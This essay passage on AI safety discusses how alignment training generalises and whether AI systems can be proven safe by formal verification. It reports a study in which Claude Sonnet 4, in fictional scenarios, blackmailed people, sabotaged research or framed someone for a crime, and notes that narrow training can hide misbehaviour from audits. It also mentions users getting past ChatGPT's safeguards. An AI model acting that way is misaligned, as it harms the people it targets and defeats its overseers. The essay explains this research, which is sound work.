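A developer could collect pairs of prompts on which the model breaks the rule and train it on better answers. The violation rate would probably fall on those pairs, but it is less certain to fall on other pairs.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with a different kind of misbehaviour. The researchers placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%, and adding more of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

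Training on cases that resembled the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it. A penalty for negative slopes has a similar weakness because it acts only at the sampled points.

Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training on conversations they wrote in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. In the test, the AI faces the dilemma itself, but these conversations still reduced misbehaviour as much as the larger set of cases resembling the test had, with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The resulting model also did best on the overall audit measure. Trained behaviour can therefore carry over to new situations, but developers can find out whether it does only by testing situations they kept out of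 the training. These experiments used older Claude models. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team still wrote, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### The case for proving safety

Some researchers conclude that powerful AI systems need proofs, not just tests. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

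- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The barrier certificates in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* are a small example of this idea. For the water tank, the formula for the next water level is the world model, "below 4 litres" is the specification, and checking the corners of the boxes is the verification. This method works because the tank is monotone, but many real systems are not, because some of their parts compete with or inhibit others.

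Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can't justify high confidence, since testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare this to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

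They also rank verification methods from 0, for no guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to read and check. A standard set of directional tests would be at level 2, and randomly generated tests could reach level 3. The proof that non-negative weights make a network monotone is short enough for level 10, but it proves only monotonicity.

A public specification would also have political advantages. Regulators and citizens could argue about what it permits, and countries that don't trust each other could check the same proof. The speaker in the talk *Provably Safe AI* proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks at least a quantitative safety bound. The talk describes what the speaker calls a toy example, in which software analysed a small neural network trained to add numbers, wrote a Python program that does the same thing, and proved the program correct for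 all numbers. Addition also has an exact definition, unlike most of what people ask of a language model.

### Can anyone specify harm?

The main objection is that nobody can write the specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge much of this difficulty. Whether a chatbot's advice causes harm can depend on countless facts about the recipient and the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail when a capable system optimises for it. The burglar's second request is a simple example, since it lowers the measured risk without lowering the real one.

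The world model is just as hard to build. *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that asking for a proof that a piece of DNA is safe for people is like asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. An error in the world model or the specification can make a proof worthless even if every step is valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies:

- A specification can be stricter than necessary. For example, it could forbid a system to influence anything outside a narrow area, which would also rule out many harmless actions.
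- Safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. It is hard to specify which images show a pedestrian, but easier to specify that a car must not hit one.
- Other approaches to AI safety also have to formalise what a system should aim for, so the difficulty is not unique to proofs.
- AI systems can help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two of them disagree.
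- Some useful guarantees don't require a definition of harm. Examples include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens.

The last reply is the most convincing, because it replaces "harm" with something engineers can define. But it also guarantees less, since a synthesiser that refuses a list of known pathogens may still make a new one. A strict specification also has a commercial cost, because a chatbot that can't influence its users is not much use to them. The comparison with other approaches is less convincing, because imperfect training can still make a model better on average, whereas a proof based on the wrong specification can create false confidence.

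*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority and notes that a guarantee can be limited to some modules of a system.

### Cheaper proofs for ordinary software

Verifying software used to take experts years, which was another objection to relying on proofs, but that is changing quickly. In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann argued that writing proofs is an ideal task for language models, because it doesn't matter if they make things up. A small, trusted program checks each proof, and if the proof is invalid, the model tries again.

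Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs that run the libraries on automatically generated inputs. They show that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee applies to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

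This is strong evidence that the verifier is becoming practical. It is much weaker evidence about the specification, because "the advice does no harm" lacks the precise meaning of "the program doesn't crash". Tolmach and Klaus write in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that, as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the Anthropic project fits their description.

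Making proofs easier to produce could still make general-purpose models safer, because much of the code around a model is ordinary software. A developer could prove that the masking program never lets an email assistant issue a delete command, and that no request reaches the model without passing through the gate. Both statements would hold however the model behaved, but neither is about harm, so a burglar who poses as a locksmith would still get an answer.
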